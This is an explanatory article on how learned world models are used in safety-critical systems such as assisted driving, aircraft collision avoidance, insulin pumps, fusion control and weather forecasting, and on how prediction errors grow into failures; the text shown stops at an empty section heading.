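# World models in safety-critical systems: what dependability requires of learned predictions

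## What is a world model, and what does it mean to depend on one?

A world model predicts the future states of an environment, usually given the actions a system might take in it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by running "working models" of the world in their heads before they act. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 implemented this idea in a program that learned a model from experience and planned with it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that every system that interacts with the world needs such a model. For a simple controller, the model is a set of differential equations that an engineer wrote. A self-driving car must build its model of the local road and everyone on it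 as it drives, using perception software trained on data.

Cars, aircraft, robots, medical devices and industrial plants all use predictions in places where a wrong one can injure or kill somebody. Engineers call such systems safety-critical and say they should have dependability, the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. The vocabulary of dependability comes from work on hardware and hand-written software. Most of it also applies to learned predictors, though the fit is imperfect.

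### What the model computes

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines one as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, within the limits of finite computing power. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, does not count a program as a world model just because it generates plausible future video. For questions of safety, it is most useful to define a world model by its function, because the definition then applies whatever kind of network the model uses.

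Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a world model in *Towards Safe World Models*. A system cannot directly access the true state of its surroundings, so the model works from a history h of everything the system's sensors have recorded and every action it has taken. The model condenses this history into an internal state z = e(h), where e is a learned encoder. For any candidate action a, it then gives a probability distribution p(z′ | z, a) over the next internal state z′. The full version also covers the next observation, a reward, a safety cost and events such as the end of the task. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a rollout, which is a predicted sequence of states.

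The internal state z summarizes the history and can leave things out. Consider a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic into a side street. A pedestrian crossing runs over the mouth of the side street, and a parked van hides one end of it. The planner, which compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one, can turn now through a gap in the traffic, wait, or creep forward until the sensors have a view past the van. Suppose the cameras recorded a figure walking behind the van three seconds ago. If z retains the figure, a rollout can include a person stepping onto the crossing. If z has lost it, the histories with and without a pedestrian produce the same state, and the model must give the same forecast for both.

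Wang and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness in the environment. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out now or let the car go first, and even a perfect model could only give the odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the training data held few people emerging from behind vans, the model's odds for that event are poor. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is hidden behind a van fits neither category neatly. The pedestrian's presence isn't random, yet no amount of training data would reveal whether someone is there, while driving a metre forward might.

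Some world models give no measure of uncertainty. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot world model, trained at Meta, that predicts a single next state without probabilities. Its training minimises absolute error, which is lowest when the model predicts the median, so the forecast will tend to omit a future that occurs one time in twenty. That may do little harm when a robot arm is lifting a cup, but in the left turn the omitted future is the one with the pedestrian in it.

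### Three ways to use the predictions

Planning during operation puts the model inside the control loop. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an example with robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The operator supplies a picture of the desired result. At each step the planner samples many short action sequences, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and measures how far the predicted end state is from the encoded picture. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats. The arm then executes only the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. Because the planner corrects its course after every action, it can tolerate a good deal of prediction error. The developers still capped each movement at about 13 cm, because larger ones were near the edge of the range covered in training. *Grounded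 World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes goals in words instead of pictures. It completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place sub-tasks on a real arm, against 52 for a modular planner, which is respectable for a laboratory arm, although a failure rate of one in twelve would be unusable in a car.

A developer can also train a policy, the function that picks actions, on imagined experience. Real trial and error is slow, and it is often unsafe with a half-trained robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recordings of the video game Minecraft, then improved a policy entirely within the model's rollouts. The resulting agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The work is partly motivated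 by robotics, but the demonstration is in a game. A policy trained this way may never use the world model again, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still carry the model's biases. If pedestrians in the rollouts never came out from behind vans, the policy has learned to drive past vans at speed and will still do so without the model.

In testing, the model stands in for the world while another system acts. The model generates what follows from each action, and an evaluator scores the outcome. Learned predictors are increasingly used this way to test robot policies, according to *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026), and this use requires predictions that follow the supplied actions, which is a different property from looking realistic. Wang and colleagues add that the evidence is worth little unless the model is sufficiently independent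 of the system under test and covers its operating domain, the stated conditions in which that system is supposed to work. If the test model always kept the pedestrian behind the van, every driving system would pass, including one that never slows down, and the harm would come later, when somebody relied on the result.

### Designs, and what an inspector can check

Hand-written physics is the oldest design. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so at 5 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared it needs 2.5 metres. An inspector can read the equation, question its assumptions (a dry road, sound brakes) and check it against measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that in simple control systems, engineers use the equations mostly at design time, and the product contains them only indirectly, as control laws.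 Physics of this sort does not help predict whether a person will step into the road.

Latent state models learn their own variables. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) starts their history with a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, another predicted how the list would change, and a small controller used it to choose actions. The later PlaNet and Dreamer systems combined deterministic variables with random ones, so that one state could lead to several futures. Predicting such a compact state takes little compute, so a planner can compare many futures in the time available. But the numbers have no labels, so an inspector cannot easily tell whether they represent a pedestrian. MuZero, a program that plans by tree search, predicts only the rewards, values and moves that its search needs and never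 reconstructs an observation. Its state may therefore omit a hazard that made no difference to the reward in training.

Video generators, such as the Waymo World Model and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, predict the images themselves. Anyone can watch the output and spot some of the errors. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows two successive frames from the driving-scene generator DriveDreamer, with several parked vehicles missing from the second. Other errors are more troublesome because they look realistic. Footage of a pedestrian stopping at the kerb can be as convincing as footage of one walking on, and picture quality doesn't indicate which would actually happen if the car pulled out.

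Occupancy and object predictors forecast only the geometry of a scene. OccWorld, for example, forecasts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car will be occupied, while other models forecast a path for each road user that the sensors have detected. An inspector can check whether such a forecast overlaps the car's planned path, which probably makes these the easiest learned designs to check against a rule. However, every detection failure carries over into the forecast. The model forecasts no path for a pedestrian the sensors missed, and unless the designers mark unobserved space as unknown, its output is the same for a crossing with an unseen pedestrian as for an empty one. Real systems often combine designs by attaching a video or occupancy display to a core latent state, and the display may omit something that the state contains.

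### Policies, simulators and digital twins

A world model predicts the consequences of taking an action in a given situation, whereas a policy chooses an action for that situation. The literature blurs this distinction. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts the robot controllers RT-1 and OpenVLA as world models, although by the functional definition they are policies, because they turn an image and an instruction directly into movement commands. The difference matters most after an accident. If the system has a separate world model, investigators can establish whether its forecast was wrong or the planner chose badly given a correct forecast. They cannot do this with a policy alone, because it produces no forecast.

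A simulator is any executable mechanism that moves a scene forward in time, whether it is built from equations, rules, data or a mixture. A learned simulator that predicts the consequences of actions is also a world model. But a world model need not be a simulator, because a model that outputs only latent numbers does not provide a complete environment for anything to act in. For safety, how a simulator was built matters more than what it is called, because a physics simulator may come with explicit limits of validity, while a learned one has the limits of its training data, which may not have been written down. A digital twin represents one particular physical thing, such as a single turbine, and its operators keep it in step with measurements from that thing, whereas a world model of road traffic is not tied to any particular car or street.

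### Dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. Alongside the definition in terms of justified trust, it gives a second that serves as a criterion. By this criterion, a dependable system may fail, but not more often or more severely than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is its capacity to undergo repair and modification. These attributes can conflict. For example, a car that refused every left turn with a van in sight would be very safe at those junctions but would often fail to take its passengers where they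 needed to go.

The same paper defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, and trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance may be written into a contract, or it may be "unthinking". Avizienis and colleagues conclude that A's trust in B can be measured by the extent to which A lacks the means to tolerate B's failures. By that measure, a planner that acts on every forecast trusts its world model completely, however cautiously the developers describe the model. An independent emergency brake lowers that trust because it prevents some wrong forecasts from causing a collision.

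### Fault, error and failure without a bug

In this vocabulary, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure. The failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it, so the chain repeats at each level.

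*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies the chain to trained models. In the left-turn example, the predictor's training recordings might contain almost nobody emerging from behind a parked van. That gap in the data is the fault, and it leaves a weakness in the trained model, which Burton calls an insufficiency. The insufficiency stays dormant on ordinary streets. At the junction, the van and the pedestrian passing behind it form a triggering condition, and the predictor estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will step out, when people do so in one such case in five. This wrong estimate inside the car is the error. It has no effect if the pedestrian turns back, oncoming traffic holds the car where it is, or a plausibility check rejects the forecast. Otherwise the planner goes ahead with the turn and the car fails to give way, which is the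 failure. Whether it injures the pedestrian depends on a metre or two. If we treat the predictor alone as the system, the bad forecast is already a failure, and the planner receives it as a fault.

Every line of code in this story does what its programmer intended. The sensors work, the processor multiplies correctly, and the training program minimised its loss as designed. With conventional software, an investigator could compare the behaviour with a detailed specification and look for the discrepancy. Burton observes that machine learning replaces such a specification with training data, so the predictor may not have broken any written requirement. This can still count as a failure under the 2004 definitions, by which a service fails if it does not comply with its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

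Other documents define faults differently. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where everything works but the result is still not good enough. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a photodetector that loses sensitivity under ISO 26262 and aerosols that scatter the sensor's signal under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 opposes treating insufficiencies as faults, on the grounds that they need different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes this separation because engineers must then keep two frameworks consistent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows another standard, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the order in Avizienis. The broad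 2004 usage has a practical advantage, since it counts a gap in the data as a fault and so lets engineers apply the established means of dealing with faults.

Avizienis and colleagues list four such means. Fault prevention stops faults from arising, as when developers record more junctions with parked vans before they train the predictor. Fault tolerance stops faults from turning into failures. In the left turn, this could be a runtime guard, a separate component that checks each proposed action as the car drives and makes the car creep whenever part of the crossing is out of view. Fault removal finds and corrects faults, as when testers stage the scene with a dummy, find that the predictor misses it, and retrain. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause, such as how many dangerous forecasts to expect in a million left turns. Prevention and tolerance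 enable a system to deliver a trustworthy service, and removal and forecasting give grounds for believing that it can.

For learned predictors, the dispute is mostly about those grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions. The dependability perspective requires the people who build and assess a critical system to understand almost completely how it works and what its hazards are. On this view, nobody can understand a large neural network that well, because its weights are hard to analyse and testing covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so safety has to come from guards simple enough for engineers to understand in full. The trustworthiness perspective holds that careful training, analysis, testing and restriction can justify some confidence in the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and work towards the dependability end. They also point out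 that a guard usually checks a proposed action by simulating it against a model of the surroundings. If that model is the learned one, the guard depends on it as heavily as the planner does, and at the junction it too would find the crossing empty.

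## Which safety-critical systems rely on predictions of their surroundings?

Engineers built predictions into safety-critical systems long before they could learn predictive models from data. An airliner's collision-avoidance unit projects the paths of nearby aircraft, and an insulin pump projects its wearer's blood glucose, both using hand-written models. Cars, fusion experiments and weather centres now use learned predictors for similar purposes. Their forecasts range from a tenth of a second to two weeks ahead, and the consequences of a wrong forecast also vary widely.

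### Cars

Most automated cars divide driving among software modules. Perception detects the other road users, prediction gives each of them one or more likely paths, and planning picks a path for the car that stays clear of them. Predictions commonly look six seconds ahead, and a car at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in that time. After a wrong prediction, the car may pull into another road user's path, or brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. In 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software mispredicted how the bus would move. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Wang Liang of Baidu, a Chinese company with a large driverless taxi service, criticises the division into modules because errors compound from one to the next.

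Several carmakers, most of them Chinese, now say that a world model runs in the car itself. Nearly all these cars offer what the industry calls Level 2 assistance. The software steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, so the driver is the main backup. *渗透率冲到70%！中国智驾真把欧洲车企卷傻了* (失魂引, 2026) quotes a ministry official who put the share of passenger cars in China with such assistance at 70.5% in 2026, and the share with a version that follows a navigation route at 34.2%. Those figures include software with and without a world model.

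NIO put the first version of its NIO World Model into cars in May 2025. Li (2025), in *World models new driver for auto autonomy*, reported that it can simulate 216 possible scenarios within 100 milliseconds and then select the best path. A car at 60 km/h moves less than two metres in that time, so the planner is fast enough, but the 216 scenarios may not include the one that actually happens. The full-size model does not run in the cars. According to ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO's World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025), it is a training model that NIO can distil for the vehicle by training a smaller model to imitate it. Evidence about the large model is therefore only indirect evidence about the small one.

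In January 2026 NIO began sending the second version of its world model to more than 460,000 cars. The rollout followed mixed feedback from early users, according to GlobalChinaEV's *NIO rolls out World Model 2.0 ADAS upgrade with Banyan 3.3.0* (2026). A later release went to more than 700,000 cars, some up to four years old, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars*. NIO unveiled a third version on 25 November 2026 and planned to start filing it with regulators in December. The company says drivers intervened over 40% less often in complex conditions than with the previous version (Monika, 2026, *NIO unveils NWM 3.0, NOMI Intelligence 4.0 at NIO IN 2026*). The figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, and drivers also intervene less when they trust a system more, whether or not it has improved.

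XPeng has published more about how its model works in *X-Foresight* (PWM Team, XPeng, 2026), which describes a network that reads video from seven cameras along with the car's own motion. It predicts the car's next action, a bird's-eye plot of the surroundings, and a compressed version of each camera's future view. The network works in blocks of about one second. Later in training, the developers space the blocks three seconds apart, which extends the horizon without extra computation. A separate renderer turns the compressed predictions into pictures, which the network takes in as new observations to produce a rollout. The paper shows example rollouts at two, four and six seconds.

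XPeng trained the network on about 280,000 hours of driving, in which some 6% of the clips involve pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users. Since most driving is uneventful, the developers sample some moments more often than others. They score each moment k by

w(k) = Σ max ( λₓ|aₓ| + λᵧ|aᵧ| ),

where aₓ and aᵧ are the car's forward and sideways accelerations, the λs are weights, and the sum runs over three time windows (just before, just after and somewhat later). A moment scores high if the recorded driver braked or swerved around then. This is a sensible way to find danger that the driver noticed. It would give a near miss that the driver never noticed the same low score as an empty road, though, and those are moments at which a better forecast would be worth a great deal.

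X-Foresight is now in customers' cars. XPENG (2026) states that it has fully integrated the model into VLA 2.0, its driving software, where it provides "core decision support", and that customers used the assistance for over half their mileage in the first month of VLA 2.0's release. 闫 (2026), in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级*, describes the version presented in August 2026 as the first to bring X-Foresight into a car, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September. According to Lei Tech, the six-second forecasts include whether a vehicle in the next lane will cut in and whether the car ahead is about to stop. The company's figures need some care because reports of the same event disagree. Lei Tech writes that the new model is over 1.5 times the size of mainstream competitors, while 闫 writes that it is over 15 times.

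How the car uses the forecast is less clear. The network could compute a six-second rollout and use it to choose an action, or it could output the action directly, with prediction serving only to improve what it learned in training. The published design permits both, but only the first is sure to give investigators a forecast to examine after a crash. Combining forecast and action in one network can also make both fail together because they share representations, a risk Wang and colleagues point out for hybrid designs in general. If the network misses a cyclist, neither the predicted scene nor the chosen action will account for the cyclist, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

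Limited computing power in the car also forces the developers to discard detail. XPeng's related X-Mind design compresses 12 future frames into 96 tokens, or eight per frame, and retains information such as road layout and the state of traffic lights, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏世界模型进化出预测未来能力* (2026). An average trajectory error does not show whether eight tokens can also represent a child between two parked cars.

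Huawei's driving system was in 1.4 million vehicles at the end of 2025, by GlobalChinaEV's count. It uses a "World Engine" in the cloud for training and a "World Action Model" in the vehicle. Huawei also lists automatic emergency braking that operates from 1 to 150 km/h, and warns that the system is an assistance feature and that drivers must remain attentive. The braking is a useful backup to the extent that it does not rely on the same perception as the driving model. Momenta, which supplies several carmakers, announced mass production of its own world model at the 2026 Beijing motor show, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

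Western companies have released less of this to customers. Nvidia's design for cars runs conventional software alongside a learned model. Each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that Mercedes will sell cars with software from the London company Wayve within two years, again as driver assistance. Wayve offers its world model, GAIA-3, for a different purpose, validating driving systems, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025).

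The companies with large driverless services also describe their world models as testing tools. Waymo (2026) presents its model as a simulator, and Baidu's Wang Liang calls his an "examiner". Baidu's taxis have driven more than 240 million kilometres without a driver, according to Gasgoo. That record comes from systems that predict the road, so it provides little evidence of how well world models drive. XPeng may soon provide some such evidence. 闫 reports that the company's robotaxi, which uses the new software, has permission for tests in Guangzhou without a safety driver.

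### Aircraft

Airliners carry a last-resort system called TCAS II, which orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It projects both paths forward in straight lines and applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X, its designated successor, uses a probabilistic model of aircraft motion instead. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory described the method in 2012.

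The model describes an encounter by a handful of numbers: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time τ until they are dangerously close horizontally, and the advice now on the pilot's display. From one second to the next, each aircraft may accelerate up or down by a random amount, and a pilot who has received advice begins to follow it after a random delay. The designers assign a very large cost to a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and small costs to each alert and each change of advice. A computer on the ground then works backwards from τ = 0, where the outcome is known, to about 40 seconds earlier:

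J(τ, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(τ − 1, s′, a′).

The expected cost J of giving advice a in situation s is its immediate cost C plus the average cost of the situations s′ that may follow, assuming that the system gives the best advice a′ from then on. The results fill a large table. Once a second in flight, the unit estimates the current situation, with probabilities that reflect its sensors' errors, looks up the expected cost of each piece of advice, and issues the advice with the lowest expected cost. It computes no rollouts in flight because the table already accounts for their consequences. The table also lets the system stay silent for a few more seconds when the situation resolves itself in most possible futures, which reduces needless alerts.

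An inspector can read and dispute every assumption in this model, although nobody can read the whole table. The assumption about pilots matters as much as the one about aircraft. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed its TCAS order to descend and the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Controllers and the pilots' own eyes also protect against collisions, but at Überlingen the controller's instruction defeated the protection TCAS provided.

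Standards bodies published the ACAS X specification for airliners in 2018 and the version for large drones, ACAS Xu, in 2020. Most airliners still carry TCAS II. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu tables into neural networks, which became a popular subject for safety proofs, but the standard itself uses the tables.

### Robots near people and patients

Factories that let people work beside robot arms mostly use a very crude forecast of human movement. Under the rule for speed and separation monitoring, now part of the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, the controller assumes that a person may walk straight at the robot, typically at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to react and stop, the person could cover 0.8 metres, so the arm must begin to stop when the person is that far away, plus the distance the arm travels in that time and a margin for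 sensor error. The forecast is usually wrong because people seldom walk straight at robots, but the error is safe because it makes the robot stop earlier than necessary.

A learned predictor of where people will go could let the arm work faster and closer to them, but it would reduce that protection. Such predictors are still mostly confined to laboratories, as are learned world models that plan an arm's movements, such as V-JEPA 2. Stopping is an excellent backup for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking humanoid that cuts its motors falls over and may land on someone.

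Surgical robots in routine use mostly reproduce the surgeon's hand movements and do not need to predict anything. Learned surgical simulators exist for training and testing. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins team's robot clipped and cut gallbladder vessels in pig organs on its own, but it used a policy with no separate world model.

Radiation treatment is a better example of prediction in clinical use. The CyberKnife, a robot arm that carries a radiation source, follows a lung tumour as it moves with the patient's breathing. Cameras continuously track markers on the chest, occasional X-rays show where the tumour is, and software fits a model that relates the markers' positions to the tumour's. The arm lags by roughly a tenth of a second, so the software extrapolates the breathing and aims at where the tumour will be. A bad extrapolation sends radiation into healthy tissue. The next X-ray reveals accumulated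 error, and the system can pause the beam while staff refit the model. The predictor is learned only in a modest sense, from a few minutes of one patient's breathing, and clinics have used it for about two decades.

### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need injected insulin, but too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. An automated delivery system connects an insulin pump to a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every five minutes. The system must predict glucose levels because injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and keeps acting for several hours, so a controller that responded only after glucose rose or fell would always be late.

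Control-IQ, a widely used insulin delivery system, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It raises the background dose if the forecast exceeds 160 mg/dL, lowers it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the forecast exceeds 180, it can also give part of a correction dose. Omnipod 5, also in everyday use, forecasts 60 minutes ahead. Both systems use equations with a few parameters adjusted to the wearer.

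Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to use Control-IQ or an ordinary pump with a sensor. Over six months, the time that Control-IQ users spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The trial measured the whole system, including alarms and the wearer's own decisions, so good results required only forecasts accurate enough for the dosing rules. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, because the pump's infusion set failed, which no glucose forecast could have fixed.

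The surroundings that these insulin pumps predict include the wearer's behaviour. An unannounced meal or an unplanned run can spoil the forecast, and lying on the sensor can produce a false low reading. As safeguards, the pump limits doses, can suspend delivery, and sounds an alarm so that the wearer eats sugar. Suspending delivery does not remove insulin already in the body. Developers usually test learned controllers on simulated patients first, but some have reached small trials. In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural network in 15 people and found that glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time, compared with 87% for the conventional algorithm that the network had learned to imitate.

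### Fusion experiments

A tokamak holds a plasma, a very hot gas, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces break and reconnect, heat escapes, and the plasma may collapse within milliseconds and release its energy into the walls. This can damage expensive components but doesn't injure people, since nobody stands near a running tokamak.

Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned predictor to prevent tearing instabilities at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They trained a network on records of earlier experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood T of tearing from its present state and the next control settings. They then trained a policy inside this model. The policy earned a reward equal to the normalised pressure as long as T stayed below a threshold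 k, and a negative reward of k − T otherwise, so it learned to raise the pressure but ease off before the plasma tore. In the real machine, the policy adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape. It kept the plasma stable under conditions in which a comparison run with conventional control ended in a disruption. The forecasts gave up to 300 milliseconds of warning, which is ample time for a computer to respond but too short for a human operator.

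The demonstration covered only a few runs on one machine. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025) later combined physical equations with a neural network to plan how to shut down the plasma in the Swiss tokamak TCV. Only five of its 311 training runs were in the high-performance regime that matters for reactors. The resulting plans improved real shutdowns, and one experiment, which deliberately went slightly beyond the data, succeeded with a plasma current 20% above the baseline. These methods remain experimental, with backup from systems that inject gas or frozen pellets to soften a disruption and from walls built to survive some failures. A power-producing reactor would store far more energy and could tolerate far fewer failures.

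### Weather warnings

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned global weather model, AIFS, as an operational service since February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. AIFS predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast is a rollout of 60 steps. National weather services turn such forecasts into warnings, which authorities use to decide whether to evacuate people. A missed storm can leave a town unprepared, and repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

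AIFS does very well on average scores. At its launch, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Its record on the strength of extremes is worse. Learned models of this type have tended to forecast cyclones that are too weak, partly because blurring uncertain features minimises average error, and partly because a grid of about 30 km is too coarse for a cyclone's core. The ensemble version, which produces many forecasts, blurs less because its training rewards a realistic spread among them, but it has the same coarse grid.

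Learned models also have trouble with events outside their training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to trade worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on storms by removing all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, another learned weather model. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead, an error that could give dangerous false reassurance. It did better when the training data retained strong storms from another ocean basin. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model was more accurate than three leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

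Despite these results, learned models can forecast some extremes well. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, trained on both global weather data and a database of observed storms, gave forecasters some of the best track and intensity predictions of the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. ECMWF continues to run its physics-based model alongside AIFS, so forecasters can compare two predictions with different weaknesses.

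### How the applications differ

| Application | Prediction and horizon | Who or what acts | Result of a bad prediction | Backup | Predictor and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance with an in-car world model | Other road users, future camera views; up to 6 s | Driving software | Collision, needless braking | Supervising driver, emergency brake | Learned; in customers' cars |
| Driverless taxis | Paths of other road users; several seconds | Driving software | Collision, needless braking | Slowing or stopping, separate safety checks | Largely learned; deployed |
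| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS X) | Vertical motion of two aircraft; about 40 s | Pilots, on some aircraft the autopilot | Collision, harmful manoeuvre | Air traffic control, pilots' eyes | Hand-built, with tables computed in advance; standardised, most airliners still use TCAS II |
| Robots near people | Nearest possible approach of a person; time needed to stop | Robot controller | Impact, crushing | Protective stop, limits on force | Hand-built worst case deployed; learned forecasts experimental |
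| Robotic radiation treatment | Tumour position; about 0.1 s | Robot arm | Radiation into healthy tissue | X-ray checks, beam hold | Fitted to each patient; deployed |
| Insulin delivery | Blood glucose; 30 to 60 min | Pump | Dangerously low or high glucose | Dose limits, cut-off, alarms, eating sugar | Mostly hand-built; deployed. Neural networks in small trials |
| Fusion plasma control | Tearing instability; up to 0.3 s | Heating and shape controls | Disruption, damage to the machine | Gas or pellet injection, robust walls | Learned; experimental |
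| Weather warnings | Global weather; up to 15 days | Forecasters, authorities, the public | Missed or false warning | Physics-based models, human judgement | Learned and hand-built together; operational |

Whether a person can act as a backup depends on how much time they have. A forecaster has hours to question a prediction and compare it with another. An insulin user has minutes after an alarm, but may sleep through it. A pilot has only seconds but has trained to respond. The driver of an assisted car has perhaps two seconds and may not have been watching the road. In a tokamak, there is too little time for a person to respond, so the backup has to be another machine.

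Much also depends on whether the system has a safe state to retreat to. A factory arm can stop, and a car can often slow down. Slowing down can also help the car identify what is ahead. The National Academies give the example of an object 100 metres away that the vision system cannot identify at first but may recognise as the car approaches slowly. But a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. An aircraft cannot stop, so ACAS X has to choose between advising a manoeuvre and issuing no alert. Stopping an insulin pump is safe for a while but then becomes dangerous. Even shutting down a plasma can trigger the disruption that the operators want to avoid.

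New measurements correct a car's forecast many times a second, an ACAS X forecast every second, a glucose forecast every five minutes and a weather forecast every few hours. Frequent correction limits how far a rollout can drift, but it helps only while the action can still change. A glucose sensor may show within five minutes that a forecast was wrong, but by then the pump has delivered insulin that will act for hours. A car gets its correction within a fraction of a second, which may still be too late if it has already pulled out in front of a cyclist.

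## How does a wrong prediction become an accident?

A wrong forecast causes harm only if it changes what a system does. A car's world model can misplace a lorry two lanes away by several metres, and the planner may still choose the same path it would have chosen with a perfect forecast, but an error of thirty centimetres in a cyclist's predicted path may matter a great deal. Unfortunately, errors are not spread evenly between places where they matter and places where they don't, because the way a system builds and uses its forecasts enlarges some errors and selects others.

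### Errors that grow along a rollout

After the first step of a rollout, the model is predicting from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most e. Suppose also that two states a distance d apart lead, one step later and under the same action, to states at most L·d apart. The number L measures how strongly the environment magnifies a small difference. At each step the old error can grow by a factor of L, and the model can add a new error of up to e:

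d(t + 1) ≤ L·d(t) + e.

If the rollout starts from a perfectly known state, the error after H steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

which becomes eH when L = 1.

A model that predicts a car's position ten times a second, with a one-step error of 0.02 m, takes 50 steps to predict five seconds ahead. Over those 50 steps, the error bound is 1 m if L = 1 and about 23 m if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.2 m, however long the rollout. A car whose steering keeps pulling it back to the middle of its lane behaves like the L = 0.9 case. Two drivers merging into one lane can behave like the L = 1.1 case, since half a metre may decide who goes first, and the two possible futures then diverge quickly.

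The bound describes the worst case, in which every error has the maximum size and points in the same direction, and the environment magnifies the total as much as possible at every step. If L = 1 and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical total after 50 steps is about 0.14 m. But if the model has a consistent bias, such as always predicting slightly stronger braking than the car delivers, the errors accumulate roughly as the bound allows.

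The bound can be too optimistic because e has to hold at every state in the rollout, including states the model itself produced, but developers usually measure e on recorded data. If a rollout reaches states unlike any in the recordings, its error can exceed the supposed worst case. Wang and colleagues also distinguish this growth of error inside the model from what happens once the system acts. A wrong action takes the real car somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and its next camera images come from there.

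Shorter rollouts accumulate less error, but they can end before the danger appears. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 77 m to stop. Without braking, it covers less than 56 m in two seconds. A two-second rollout therefore shows no collision with a stationary obstacle 70 m ahead, although the car can no longer stop in time.

### Searching for the most optimistic mistake

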